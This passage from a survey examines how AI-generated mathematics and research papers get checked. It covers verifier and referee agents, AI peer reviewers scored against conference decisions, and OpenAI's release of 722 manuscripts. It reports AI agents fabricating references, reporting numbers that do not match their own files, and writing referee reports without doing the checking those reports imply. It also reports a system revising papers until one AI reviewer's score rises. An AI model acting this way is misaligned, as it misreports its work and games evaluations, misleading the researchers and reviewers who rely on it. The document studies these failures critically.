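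Aletheia stops when its verifier approves a solution, but Bolzano stops when the rounds run out, so a "completed" run may have solved nothing. Bolzano's verifier determines what the provers see next but doesn't select the results people read. If it accepts a false lemma, the lemma stays in the shared documents, and Zámečník and colleagues warn that later agents may repeat it with growing confidence. Extra rounds can therefore make an error look better established without anyone having checked it again.

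The team first used Bolzano on eight problems chosen by experts, and people sometimes gave it strategic advice. Experts checked all eight proofs, and the team classified six of the results as publishable research. In the larger experiments, Bolzano worked without human guidance on individual problems.

### How 3,800 attempts became 214 solutions

An AI workflow extracted the problems from four collections of papers. A later version also searched the literature, excluded problems that seemed already solved, and wrote out the definitions each problem needed. Bolzano used GPT-5.5 for four rounds on the first two collections in the table and GPT-5.6 Sol for two rounds on the others.

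| Source of the problems | Attempted | Promising | Reported solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | 90 |
| Papers accepted to STOC 2026 | 420 | 41 | 4 |
| Earlier papers from STOC, FOCS and SODA | 900 | 57 | 40 |
| Midsummer Combinatorial Workshop | 880 | 137 | 80 |
| Total | 3,800 | 485 | 214 |

STOC, FOCS and SODA are leading conferences in theoretical computer science. An answer was "promising" if Bolzano flagged it as a possible solution and the team selected it for human assessment. Nobody systematically reviewed the other 3,300 or so answers.

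The "solved" column mixes two standards. The team carefully checked the four solutions from STOC 2026, and the source papers' authors confirmed them. The other 210 are estimates, based partly on language models' judgments of whether an answer addresses the source question and is substantially correct. Zámečník and colleagues consider the estimates reasonable because source-paper authors sent feedback on many of the results, but do not report how often those authors agreed. The total may also count some problems twice, because the collections can overlap.

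Under the stricter standard, the team counted only four of the 41 promising answers from STOC 2026 as solutions. In the other three collections, it counted between 36% and 70% of the promising answers, and the same shares would have given 15 to 29 solutions for STOC 2026. The team sent four selected results to the source authors, who confirmed all of them, but the other 37 have no published verdict. Four out of 420 is therefore a lower bound on the success rate.

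Some promising answers also went through an audit by a language model. To pass, an answer had to address a question the source paper really asks, under its intended reading, and give a substantially correct proof. The auditor compared the answer with the paper and treated the extracted wording only as a hint. This guards against Bolzano solving the wrong problem because the workflow dropped an assumption. If the paper itself misstates its question, as happened with Erdős problem 75, the audit will not detect the error. Substantial partial progress could also pass, so a pass did not always mean a full solution.

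The team found that some answers omitted assumptions, used invalid arguments, proved weaker statements than those posed in the source, or rediscovered known results. They don't say how common each problem was.

### Four answers from STOC 2026 papers

Two of the four confirmed results show how much checking can vary between answers. In the first, on polynomial inequalities, Bolzano constructed a strongly convex (bowl-shaped) polynomial *p*(*x*, *y*) of degree four, with rational coefficients, that is ≤ 0 at exactly one point, which is irrational. The inequality *p* ≤ 0 therefore has a solution, but no algorithm can write it in fractions.

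A degree-four polynomial in one variable with rational coefficients cannot be convex and reach zero only at an irrational number. That number would be a double root, and so would its partner, as −√2 is the partner of √2, so the polynomial would reach zero at two points. Any example therefore needs a second variable. A mathematician can check Bolzano's example directly.

The second result compares two ways of computing with matrices. The problem is to decide, given *m* pairs of inputs, whether both members of some pair are true. A *monotone span program* assigns each input one or more rows of numbers and outputs yes if the rows of the true inputs can be combined to make a fixed target row. Two rows per pair are enough, so 20 pairs need only 40 rows. For the *i*th pair, one row is the target minus *e*<sub>*i*</sub> and the other is *e*<sub>*i*</sub>, where *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is a row with a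 single 1 in its own column. These two rows add up to the target, and no selection without a complete pair can produce it.

Bolzano proved that a related type of program, the column-full-rank monotone rank program, needs exactly *m*2<sup>*m*</sup> rows, or about 21 million for 20 pairs. Anyone can test the 40-row program, but checking that no smaller rank program exists requires reading the proof.

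The other two results were a low-memory algorithm for detecting a hidden pattern in a graph and a lower bound on the depth of certain quantum circuits. For the quantum result and the convex polynomial, the source authors reviewed only the main idea of the proof. "Confirmed by the authors" therefore covers two levels of checking across the four results.

### A study of Banach spaces by specialists

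In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) kept to their own field, Banach spaces, so that they could check the mathematics themselves. Banach spaces are spaces of vectors, often infinite-dimensional, with a suitable notion of length. An automatic pipeline searched papers for questions that looked narrow enough to attempt, and AI agents tried to solve them. Acuaviva and Acuaviva report that many of the claimed full solutions passed checking.

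This encouraged them to try harder problems. The specialists Tomasz Kania and Kevin Beanland each proposed two, and Antonio Acuaviva proposed a fifth. The models produced proofs for all five. The researchers then read the proofs, checked the cited results, corrected minor mistakes and rewrote the arguments. They take responsibility for the correctness of the published versions, which do not have Lean proofs.

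One of Kania's problems shows why the checker needs to know the field. In any infinite-dimensional normed space, the Elton–Odell theorem provides an infinite sequence of vectors of length 1 that are all at least 1 + ε apart, for some fixed ε > 0. Kania's problem concerns complex spaces and treats two vectors as the same if one is the other multiplied by a complex number θ of size 1. The distance between *x* and *y* becomes

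$$d(x,y) = \inf_{|\theta|=1} \lVert x - \theta y\rVert,$$

the smallest gap that such a multiplication can leave. Mathematicians already knew that every such space contains a sequence with all these distances greater than 1. The open question was whether one margin ε could work for all pairs. Distances of 1.1, 1.01, 1.001 and so on all exceed 1, but they leave no common margin. A careless reviewer could easily accept a new proof of the known result as a solution to the open problem, which is the "weaker statement" error that Bolzano's team found.

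A proposer like Kania can settle doubts about the question's meaning and about earlier work, but experts don't have time to do this for thousands of candidates.

| Results | Who checked the proofs | How the team looked for earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| FAR, 15 examined | AI agents, then the developers | Automated searches, which missed one |
| Bolzano, STOC 2026 | The team and the source authors (two proofs, two main ideas) | AI literature search, then the source authors' knowledge |
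| Bolzano, other collections | AI assessments of correctness, with feedback from authors on many results | AI literature search and AI screening for overlap |
| Banach spaces, five chosen problems | The two researchers | Background from the proposers and a check of references |

FAR's developers chose combinatorics for the same reason that Acuaviva and Acuaviva chose Banach spaces. Zámečník and colleagues acknowledge that their expertise did not cover all the fields their system worked in, so they relied on the source papers' authors. Those authors understand the question better than anyone, but they may not have time to read every AI answer.

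### Turning research value into a verdict

The automatic search in the Banach-space study targeted minor questions left open in papers. Acuaviva and Acuaviva argue that answering these questions can clarify the literature, even if nobody considers them central. A system that selects only interesting results needs a rule for how much such answers are worth.

*Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, 2026) gives an unusually explicit rule, although it applies to new conjectures and not to proofs. Agents read a published paper and propose one conjecture that builds on it. A referee agent then decides whether a strong researcher should spend substantial time on the conjecture. The burden of proof is on the conjecture, so the referee needs evidence for each favourable finding. To call a conjecture significant, for example, the referee must say what people would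 learn from settling it. To say that it isn't easy, the referee must attempt a proof and record where the attempt gets stuck.

The referee also lists objections and rates the severity of each. An agent running a different company's model checks every objection that could change the verdict.

| Referee's finding | Usual severity | Verdict if the second agent agrees |
|---|---|---|
| False | Blocking | Fail |
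| Already known | Blocking | Fail |
| Routine or uninteresting | Blocking | Fail |
| Unclear | Major | Revise |
| Easy to prove | Minor, unless the referee judges otherwise | No effect if minor |

A single upheld blocking objection stops the conjecture. A conjecture is "routine" if its answer is expected and would teach little beyond a known result, so a new conjecture can fail even if it is true and unproved. Many of the minor questions in the Banach-space project would probably fail too. This rule may be reasonable for a team choosing its next project, but it is a poor one for a team that wants to settle minor open questions in the literature.

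The referee scores each clearly stated conjecture from 1 to 3 on four criteria. For *interest*, 1 means that few people would care. Another criterion is how far settling the conjecture would advance understanding. For *ambition*, 1 means a routine exercise, 2 a substantial project and 3 a major open problem. For *new mechanisms*, 1 means that existing techniques clearly suffice, 2 that they would need real adaptation and 3 that a proof needs fundamentally new ideas.

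These marks do not decide the verdict. A conjecture could receive 3 for everything and still fail because somebody had already published it. The marks for ambition and new mechanisms are predictions about a proof that nobody has found. The referee has a budget of $3.50 and 60 steps, so "not easy" may mean only that one model made no progress within those limits. Aletheia's results on Erdős problems show that such evidence can mislead, since several problems that had stayed open for decades turned out to have short solutions.

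### Value as partial progress

*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses partial progress to decide whether a conjecture is worth attempting. The system reviews each proposal separately for research value and mathematical validity. The value review rejects restatements, direct corollaries and superficial changes of a parameter. The validity review checks definitions, quantifiers and simple extreme cases.

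A surviving conjecture also needs at least one *mechanism*, an argument that establishes part of the route to a proof or refutation. Each mechanism comes with a list of what it requires, what it proves and what it leaves open. One of their examples compares two optimisation methods that each take a step from the same point *x*, guided by different functions. Inside some region *R*, the first function has curvature at least μ, and the curvatures of the two functions differ by at most ε. If the methods arrive at *x*₁ and *x*₂, then

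$$\lVert x_1 - x_2\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\,\lVert x_2 - x\rVert.$$

With ε = 0.01 and μ = 1, the distance between the two new points is at most 1% of the length of the second method's step. But the argument works only if both points stay inside *R*, and the missing step is a proof that they do.

A separate judge agent then decides how much of the conjecture the mechanisms cover. If they establish nothing beyond routine steps, the conjecture goes back for more work. If they seem to settle it completely, MECA removes it from the list of open problems and sends it for verification. MECA keeps conjectures with a real partial argument and one to three precise gaps. The gaps are then easy for a mathematician to inspect, but this rule favours problems that known techniques can already partly solve. A conjecture that needs an entirely new idea might fail for lack of a partial argument,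 even if it is worth more.

### Comparing the judges with a mathematician

Kambhamettu and colleagues tested whether agents proposed better conjectures if they first recorded how earlier theorems built on one another. For each of 30 papers, one agent kept such a record and another worked as it liked. Three language models then read the referees' findings and chose between the two conjectures. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same both times. Of the 90 judgments, 50 favored the conjecture from the agent that kept a record, 29 favored the other, and 11 were ties.

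Chance could plausibly explain this apparent preference. Treating three opinions about the same pair as independent gives a *p*-value of 0.02, but when Kambhamettu and colleagues counted each paper once, it rose to 0.13.

The judges also rated the preferred conjectures as more significant and ambitious but less plausible. One pair concerned Wythoff Nim, a game in which players remove counters from two piles. A published theorem describes what happens to the losing positions after someone relabels finitely many positions as wins or losses. One agent proposed a refinement for a rectangular block of altered positions, and the other proposed a formula that would cover every finite alteration in a family of related games. The judges preferred the broader conjecture. The evidence for it was agreement with an earlier theorem and tests on random alterations. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge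 that language models may favour conjectures that merely sound ambitious, and a filter like FAR's could have the same weakness.

A mathematician compared 12 of the pairs without knowing which agent had written which conjecture. All 12 came from the mathematician's own papers. The mathematician agreed with the majority of the models on nine, or 75%. Some agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

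$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e} = \frac{0.75-0.53}{1-0.53} \approx 0.47,$$

where *p*<sub>*o*</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>*e*</sub> the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no more than chance. But 12 pairs are very few. Judges who agreed only by chance would still match on nine or more about one time in ten.

This comparison tests only which of two conjectures people prefer. Kambhamettu and colleagues report no comparison between the marks from 1 to 3 and mathematicians' ratings, so there is no evidence yet that an expert would find a conjecture interesting if it scored 3 for interest. A direct test would have several mathematicians mark the same conjectures, including ones the referee rejected, without seeing the model's marks.

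## AI reviewers that score agent-written papers as a conference would

Mathematics has few public judgements to test an AI reviewer's scores against, because journals rarely publish their referees' reports or name the papers they reject. Machine learning has many more, because its main conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, decide on tens of thousands of complete papers a year, and ICLR publishes its reviews and decisions, including those for rejected papers. Developers have built AI reviewers that imitate reviewing at these conferences, and use them to score papers written by agents. A paper passes if it receives a recommendation to accept or a score above some threshold.

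### The Automated Reviewer

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine learning ideas, runs the experiments, writes the papers and reviews them. Its Automated Reviewer uses the NeurIPS guidelines for human reviewers as its rubric.

1. A language model reviews the paper five times. It lists strengths and weaknesses and scores qualities such as soundness, presentation and contribution.
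2. The model then acts as area chair, the researcher who weighs up the reviews at a conference, and decides from all five whether to accept the paper.

The team compared these decisions with ICLR's real ones and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the reviewer's success rates on accepted and on rejected papers. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading, because a reviewer that rejected every paper from 2017 to 2024 would have been right 65% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%. The reviewer in *AppliedScientist* (2026) matched the conference's decision on 76.2% of 650 ICLR papers, a result that is hard to interpret for the same reason.

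| Reviewer | Accepts papers the conference accepted | Accepts papers the conference rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 83% | 45% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Human reviewers, NeurIPS 2021 | 48% | 17% | 66% |

The model's training data may include decisions from before 2025, so the second row is the cleaner test. The human row comes from an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees judged the same submissions independently. It measures how well one committee's decisions predicted the other's, on different papers from those the Automated Reviewer scored.

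Yamada and colleagues conclude that the Automated Reviewer performs about as well as people. On average it does, but it makes the opposite kind of mistake. The human reviewers rejected half of the papers that the other committee accepted, and accepted few that it rejected. The Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers that the conference rejected, which is a serious weakness in a filter for agent-written papers if most of them are poor. If 5% of a batch deserved acceptance, then at the 2025 rates 8% of the papers the Automated Reviewer accepted would deserve it, compared with 13% at the human rates.

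### What a record of past decisions can test

People can't predict conference decisions perfectly, so AI reviewers shouldn't be expected to either. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) analyzed 26,731 submissions and found that when one reviewer preferred one of two papers, another reviewer agreed 61% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites NeurIPS experiments implying that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the conference repeated its review.

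A bigger problem is that a conference's decision doesn't show whether the paper is correct. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS, like some mathematics journals, doesn't ask reviewers to verify every line. Reviewers may reject a sound paper because they find it dull, or accept a flawed one because they missed the flaw.

An AI reviewer could therefore predict decisions without detecting any errors, by looking for signs of care such as polished writing. Suppose that 80% of the human papers a conference accepts are polished, compared with 40% of those it rejects. A reviewer that accepts every polished paper and checks nothing else has a balanced accuracy of 70%, slightly better than the Automated Reviewer's. Language models write fluently whether or not the research is sound, so a batch of agent-written papers may all be polished, and this reviewer would then accept every one. Polish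 in a human paper is some evidence of the effort that also prevents mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence when a model does the writing.

This affects one of the main claims in Yamada and colleagues' study, that The AI Scientist writes better papers when it runs on newer models. The scores came from the Automated Reviewer, and they would also rise if newer models only wrote papers that looked better. The evidence from human reviewers is more limited. The team chose three manuscripts and, with the organisers' consent, submitted them to an ICLR workshop that accepts about 70% of papers. One scored above the average threshold for acceptance, but the team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

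Planting errors in papers tests detection more directly. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) inserted 357 errors, such as a reversed sign, a wrong percentage or a misreported citation, into 30 recent papers in astrophysics and machine learning. They then counted how many twelve AI reviewers found. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public tool that several studies of agent-written papers use, found 41% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, including half of the mathematical ones. The best systems found 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

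Some models found far more errors when given detailed instructions. When Zubeldia and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro only for a referee's report, it found 2% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics. It found 45% when they told it in detail what to check. GPT-5.5 found about three-quarters either way. A model can therefore write a plausible referee's report without doing the checking that the report implies, and a developer can't tell from the report's form whether the model did that checking.

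### The same reviewer on human and agent-written papers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also used the Stanford reviewer for the scores in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026). They had three commercial coding agents carry out whole research projects in 13 areas of computer science and produce 117 papers. They added 102 papers from FARS, an automated research system built by the company Analemma, and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025. The Stanford reviewer gives a score but no decision, so the team read its reviews and labelled each one as an acceptance or a rejection.

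| Source of the papers | Reviewer accepts | Average score out of 10 | Results that don't match the agent's files | Made-up references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR | 76% | 5.59 | – | – |
| Human, rejected by ICLR | 52% | 5.34 | – | – |
| Claude Code | 41% | 5.45 | 31% of papers | 36% of papers |
| FARS | 22% | 5.06 | – | – |
| Codex | 13% | 4.93 | 5% of papers | 8% of papers |
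| Kimi Code | 5% | 4.24 | 77% of papers | 72% of papers |

On the human papers, these acceptance rates give a balanced accuracy of 62%. Claude Code's papers had a higher average score than the rejected human papers, but the reviewer accepted fewer of them. A developer who reported only the average score could say the agent had matched the typical ICLR submission.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the reviewer rewarded polished framing, plausible ideas that would not work, and negative results that looked honest, without verifying the experiments behind them. Judging by the table, it may have marked papers down for thin presentation. Kimi Code's papers scored lowest and were the shortest, averaging less than one figure each, against almost five in Claude Code's. They also contained the most fabrication, but that can't explain the whole ranking, because Codex fabricated least and still scored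 below Claude Code. Thin presentation fits the order of all three agents, though three agents are too few to rule out other explanations.

The team then had the three agents review every paper with access to the author's code and logs. Average scores fell by about 0.85 for papers by Claude Code and Kimi Code, and by 0.42 for those by Codex. The agents and the team, which also inspected the papers itself, penalised three faults: reported numbers that did not match the files, experiments too small to support the conclusions, and parts of the planned method that the agent never tested. Codex's papers matched their files most often and lost the least, which suggests that access to the files lowered the scores, though stricter reviewers may account for some of the fall. Zhang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference.

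### Researchers who already knew the answer

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage per question. The original researchers reviewed the results, so the referees were unusually well prepared.

The researchers rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but the reviewers found that the choice of data and experiments was unprincipled and that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The agents had also presented negative results from small experiments as substantial findings, which the Stanford reviewer tended to reward. When the team repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures.

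Two papers is a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues think the papers were poor enough that neither bias would have changed the verdict.

In this study the AI reviewers agreed with the human ones. The agents had to seek AI reviews as they worked, and in dozens of rounds their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the researchers later made. That is encouraging, but a reviewer that rejected everything would also have agreed with the researchers, and the study included no good paper to test for this. The agents mostly responded to the criticism by adding caveats to their findings and hardly ever abandoned a weak approach, so correct reviews did little to improve the research.

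### Similar reviews and better prose

The Automated Reviewer combines five reviews because several opinions should be more reliable than one. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue in an ICML position paper, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, that today's AI reviewers agree with one another too much for this to work well.

They generated AI reviews of 60 ICLR submissions and found them more alike than the human reviews. On a measure of similarity in content and wording, where identical texts score 1, human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.81 and AI reviews averaged 0.88. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, averaging 0.55 for Claude and 0.65 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.47 for human reviews. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of more than a fifth of the papers. The difference in similarity was much smaller among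 the 75,800 reviews that ICLR 2026 received. A detector classified about a fifth of these as AI-written, and across different papers they averaged 0.49, compared with 0.47 for the rest.

Scores show the same pattern. The correlation was 0.49 between two AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between an AI reviewer's score and a human's. If the reviewers' errors also had a correlation of 0.49, the formula for an effective number of judges would make five reviews equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones. This estimate is rough, because reviewers also agree when they are both right. Five reviews from a single model, as in the Automated Reviewer, might be even less independent.

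Human reviewers often disagree among themselves, so an AI reviewer that disagrees with them isn't necessarily wrong. Baumann and colleagues also tested whether human or AI scores better predicted ICLR's decisions. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score 71% of the time. The comparison probably favours people, because most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and averaging more scores reduces noise.

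A better score may also reflect only better presentation. When a language model rewrote papers without improving their scientific content, AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points on average. The Stanford reviewer's average scores for accepted and rejected human papers differed by only 0.25, although it is a different reviewer and its scores may not be on quite the same scale. Clear writing deserves some credit, and human reviewers reward it too, but this becomes a problem when agents can produce it with almost no effort and a score is supposed to separate good research from bad. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) also found, in *BadScientist*, that AI reviewers often gave fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance even while raising concerns about the papers' integrity.

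### ScientistTwo and the reviewer it revises for

ScientistTwo, a system from Google, uses agents to revise its papers and raise their scores from an AI reviewer (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, *ScientistTwo*, 2026). The system takes the problem from a published machine-learning paper, looks for a method that beats the published one on benchmarks, and writes a new paper about it. It succeeded on 86 of 107 problems. An AI reviewer called ScholarPeer reviews each draft, and other agents run extra experiments and revise the text until the score reaches 8 out of 10 or they reach the limit on rounds.

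ScholarPeer accepted 92% of the final papers. The Stanford reviewer, which was not used in the revision, accepted 72%. Nam and colleagues also recorded both reviewers' verdicts at each stage for the 49 papers based on ICML problems.

| Rounds of review and revision | ScholarPeer accepts | Stanford reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 of 49 | 24 of 49 |
| One | 39 of 49 | 36 of 49 |
| Two | 46 of 49 | 34 of 49 |

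The first round seems to have produced improvements that any reviewer might value, such as additional experiments. After the second, ScholarPeer accepted seven more papers, but the Stanford reviewer accepted two fewer. The drop of two could be chance, but the only sign of progress in the second round was in the score that the system was trying to raise.

The two reviewers also give different results when these papers are compared with the best human work. Nam and colleagues had both score 64 human-written papers that ICML chose as spotlights, a distinction for its stronger papers. ScholarPeer gave the spotlights an average of 6.9 and ScientistTwo's ICML papers 7.6, while the Stanford reviewer gave the spotlights 6.1 and ScientistTwo's papers 5.7. A developer who had only ScholarPeer's scores might conclude that ScientistTwo writes better papers than leading researchers do.

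Even the Stanford reviewer's 72% acceptance rate is weak evidence of quality, because in Zhang and colleagues' study the same tool accepted 52% of the human-written papers that ICLR had rejected. The two teams may have defined acceptance differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. A separate audit of 50 ScientistTwo papers found 11 whose description of the method did not match the code, which a reviewer that sees only the manuscript could not have discovered. Another agent then repaired those papers.

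ScientistTwo provides little evidence about mathematics. Some of the problems it works on come from optimisation, game theory and learning theory, but it keeps an idea only if the idea improves on published benchmark results. None of the stages that Nam and colleagues list checks a proof.

### From experiments to proofs

Most of the numbers in these studies do not apply to mathematics. The 117 papers in Zhang and colleagues' study contained fewer than one theorem or proof for every two papers, and machine-learning conferences give weight to benchmark results, which pure mathematics papers do not have. Mathematics papers are easier to check in one respect, because a proof should be in the paper, while the evidence for an experimental claim is in code and logs that the reviewer may never see. A reviewer agent that reads only the manuscript can therefore in principle check the whole argument,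 except for computer calculations and cited theorems.

Citations remain a weak point, as Aletheia's answer to Erdős problem 652 showed. The abstract can also state a stronger theorem than the paper proves, which is similar to the mismatch between a plan and the experiments.

The effect of revising for one reviewer should carry over fully to mathematics, because it does not depend on the subject. Google's AI co-mathematician already has this weakness. Sensitivity to style probably carries over too. A score that rewards looking careful would favour solutions like those in First Proof that glossed over the hardest steps. Nobody in these studies measured how many points style would add to a mathematics paper's score.

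### Google's Paper Assistant Tool at STOC 2026

Google has tested an AI reviewer on papers made up mainly of proofs. Before the submission deadline for STOC 2026, the leading conference in theoretical computer science, it offered authors a report from the tool, now called the Paper Assistant Tool (PAT). Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) say in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* that the report summarised the paper, listed possible mistakes, often lemma by lemma, and noted minor corrections. PAT doesn't score papers or decide whether to accept them. Only the authors saw the report, and they chose how to respond to it.

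The tool ran on a version of Gemini Deep Think. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes a procedure that Google used for the STOC reports. The model writes a review, criticises its own findings, revises the review, and criticises it again before producing the final version. This is meant to remove false findings before they reach an author. But the same model makes and checks each finding, so it may repeat a misunderstanding.

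Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) give the fullest results in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*. They surveyed authors at STOC and at ICML, where Google offered a later version of the tool that also covered experiments.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92% |
| Found it very or mostly helpful | 93% | 91% |
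| Said it found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |
| Said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |

The 12% at STOC is about 14 authors, some of whose errors were serious. One author reported a simple bug that the team had missed for months and that took seven or eight pages of new or changed material to fix. Jayaram and colleagues think many of these errors would otherwise have gone unnoticed, because STOC's reviewers rarely check entire proofs. But the survey was voluntary, so authors whom the tool had helped may have been more likely to answer. The percentages reflect respondents' opinions of the reports, and nobody independently checked how many errors the tool had missed.

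To measure how many errors PAT misses, Jayaram and colleagues tested it on 26 mathematics and computer science papers that had been corrected or retracted because of mistakes in an equation or proof. PAT found 26 of the 29 mistakes, while a single request to the same underlying model found 16. In a paper on Banach spaces, the single request missed a false claim about a class of linear maps, while PAT constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem. A counterexample is the most useful kind of objection because a mathematician can check it without trusting the tool.

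This test used a newer model and a later version of PAT than the STOC authors had, so the detection rate here doesn't apply to the STOC reports. The mistakes were also already public, and some may have been in the model's training data. More importantly, every paper in the test contained an error, so a tool that marked every step of every proof as wrong would have found all 29.

Neither of Google's accounts gives the rate at which PAT wrongly flags valid proofs. Jayaram and colleagues list such false claims among the authors' most frequent complaints and say they are still working on the problem. The rate of false flags can't be worked out from the survey either, because an author who called the feedback "mostly" factual may still have had a valid proof flagged, and an author who rated it lower may have done so because of misread notation or a wrong date.

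Zubeldia and colleagues come closest to measuring how often AI reviewers wrongly object to valid proofs. They also ran their reviewers on copies of the papers without planted errors, and found that objections to the mathematics were the least reliable kind. Among the stronger systems, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections. But these figures are shares of objections, not of valid proofs, and the papers were not based on proofs. The judge that decided which mathematical objections were false was also a component of SKEPTHICAL, one of the reviewers being tested.

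Authors can tolerate many false alarms, since they know their own proof and can often dismiss a bad objection in minutes. *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*, by Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues, announced the same kind of service for ICLR 2027 authors. The missing false-alarm rate would matter much more if a conference or a research system used such a tool to reject papers. Suppose that 10% of submissions contain a serious error and the tool flags 90% of those. If it also flags 20% of the sound papers, two-thirds of the papers it flags are sound. If it flags only 2% of the sound papers, that share falls to one in six. Google could estimate the false-alarm rate by running PAT on papers whose arguments have already been formalised step by step in Lean and counting how many it declares wrong.

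## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased AI model. It published many of them before anyone had fully verified the proofs, leaving much of the evaluation to readers. Authors who use Google's tool can often tell a real objection from a mistaken one because they know their own proofs, but these manuscripts had no such authors.

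### From 4,000 problems to 372 families

The model attempted about 4,000 research problems during testing, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). OpenAI expanded these tests because the model scored too high on existing mathematics benchmarks for them to measure further progress, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The 722 manuscripts belong to 372 *families*, each of which can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs.

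Most results came from one fixed procedure. According to Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that nearly all of them took a single instruction to a single agent, although some needed several attempts. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. Two prominent claims, about the Riemann zeta function and a case of the Hodge conjecture, are among the exceptions to the procedure. The zeta manuscript was also edited for readability.

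OpenAI then published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The 372 families equal about 9% of the 4,000 problems, but this is not a success rate, because some families contain only partial solutions, some of the proofs may be wrong, and OpenAI may have left out correct answers that it considered minor.

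OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification, a company representative said, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Much of the model's effort appears to have gone into verification, based on the summaries of its reasoning that the blogger thezvi (2026) discusses in *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also had Lean proofs of many results. It consulted the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, about how to release the results, but the group has not endorsed them.

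OpenAI knew this was risky because expert feedback had already overturned one of its proofs for the First Proof problems after the company had felt confident in it. In its February account of that work, *Our First Proof submissions*, OpenAI wrote that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

### What OpenAI did not disclose

OpenAI published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, the average computing cost and the number of problems attempted. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* points out that it did not give the computing time for each problem or the prompts. OpenAI also did not name the model. thezvi quotes one line of the instructions, which told the model that even if a problem was open, "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". An instruction like this may encourage persistence, but it may also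 encourage the model to claim a solution it doesn't have. Google DeepMind's Aletheia, by contrast, could report that it had failed to solve a problem.

Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Knowing how often the model wrongly claimed success would help even more. If it claimed to have solved 400 problems and OpenAI rejected a few of the answers, its claims would be fairly reliable. But if it claimed to have solved 2,000 and OpenAI picked out the best, most of the quality of the release would come from OpenAI's selection, and a mathematician using the same model alone would see far more wrong proofs.

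It is also unclear who chose the problems. Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suspected the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI did not answer a reporter who asked. If the mathematicians are right, some of the "open problems" may be questions the model chose because it could answer them. The answers could still be valuable, but they would not be evidence that the model can solve a problem someone else set. Sutherland also says people should treat the claims about one agent and one attempt as unverified until they can use the model and reproduce the results.

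### Three withdrawals and fourteen revisions

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, less than 24 hours after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. A sign error can ruin a proof that depends on two quantities cancelling, because with the correct sign they add instead.

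One of the three, *Algebraicity of Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds*, concerns the Hodge conjecture, which says roughly that certain topological features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. The manuscript's folder is dated 18 September, so OpenAI may have had more than two weeks to check it.

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts and gave the types of correction, but the published summary counts only one of the types.

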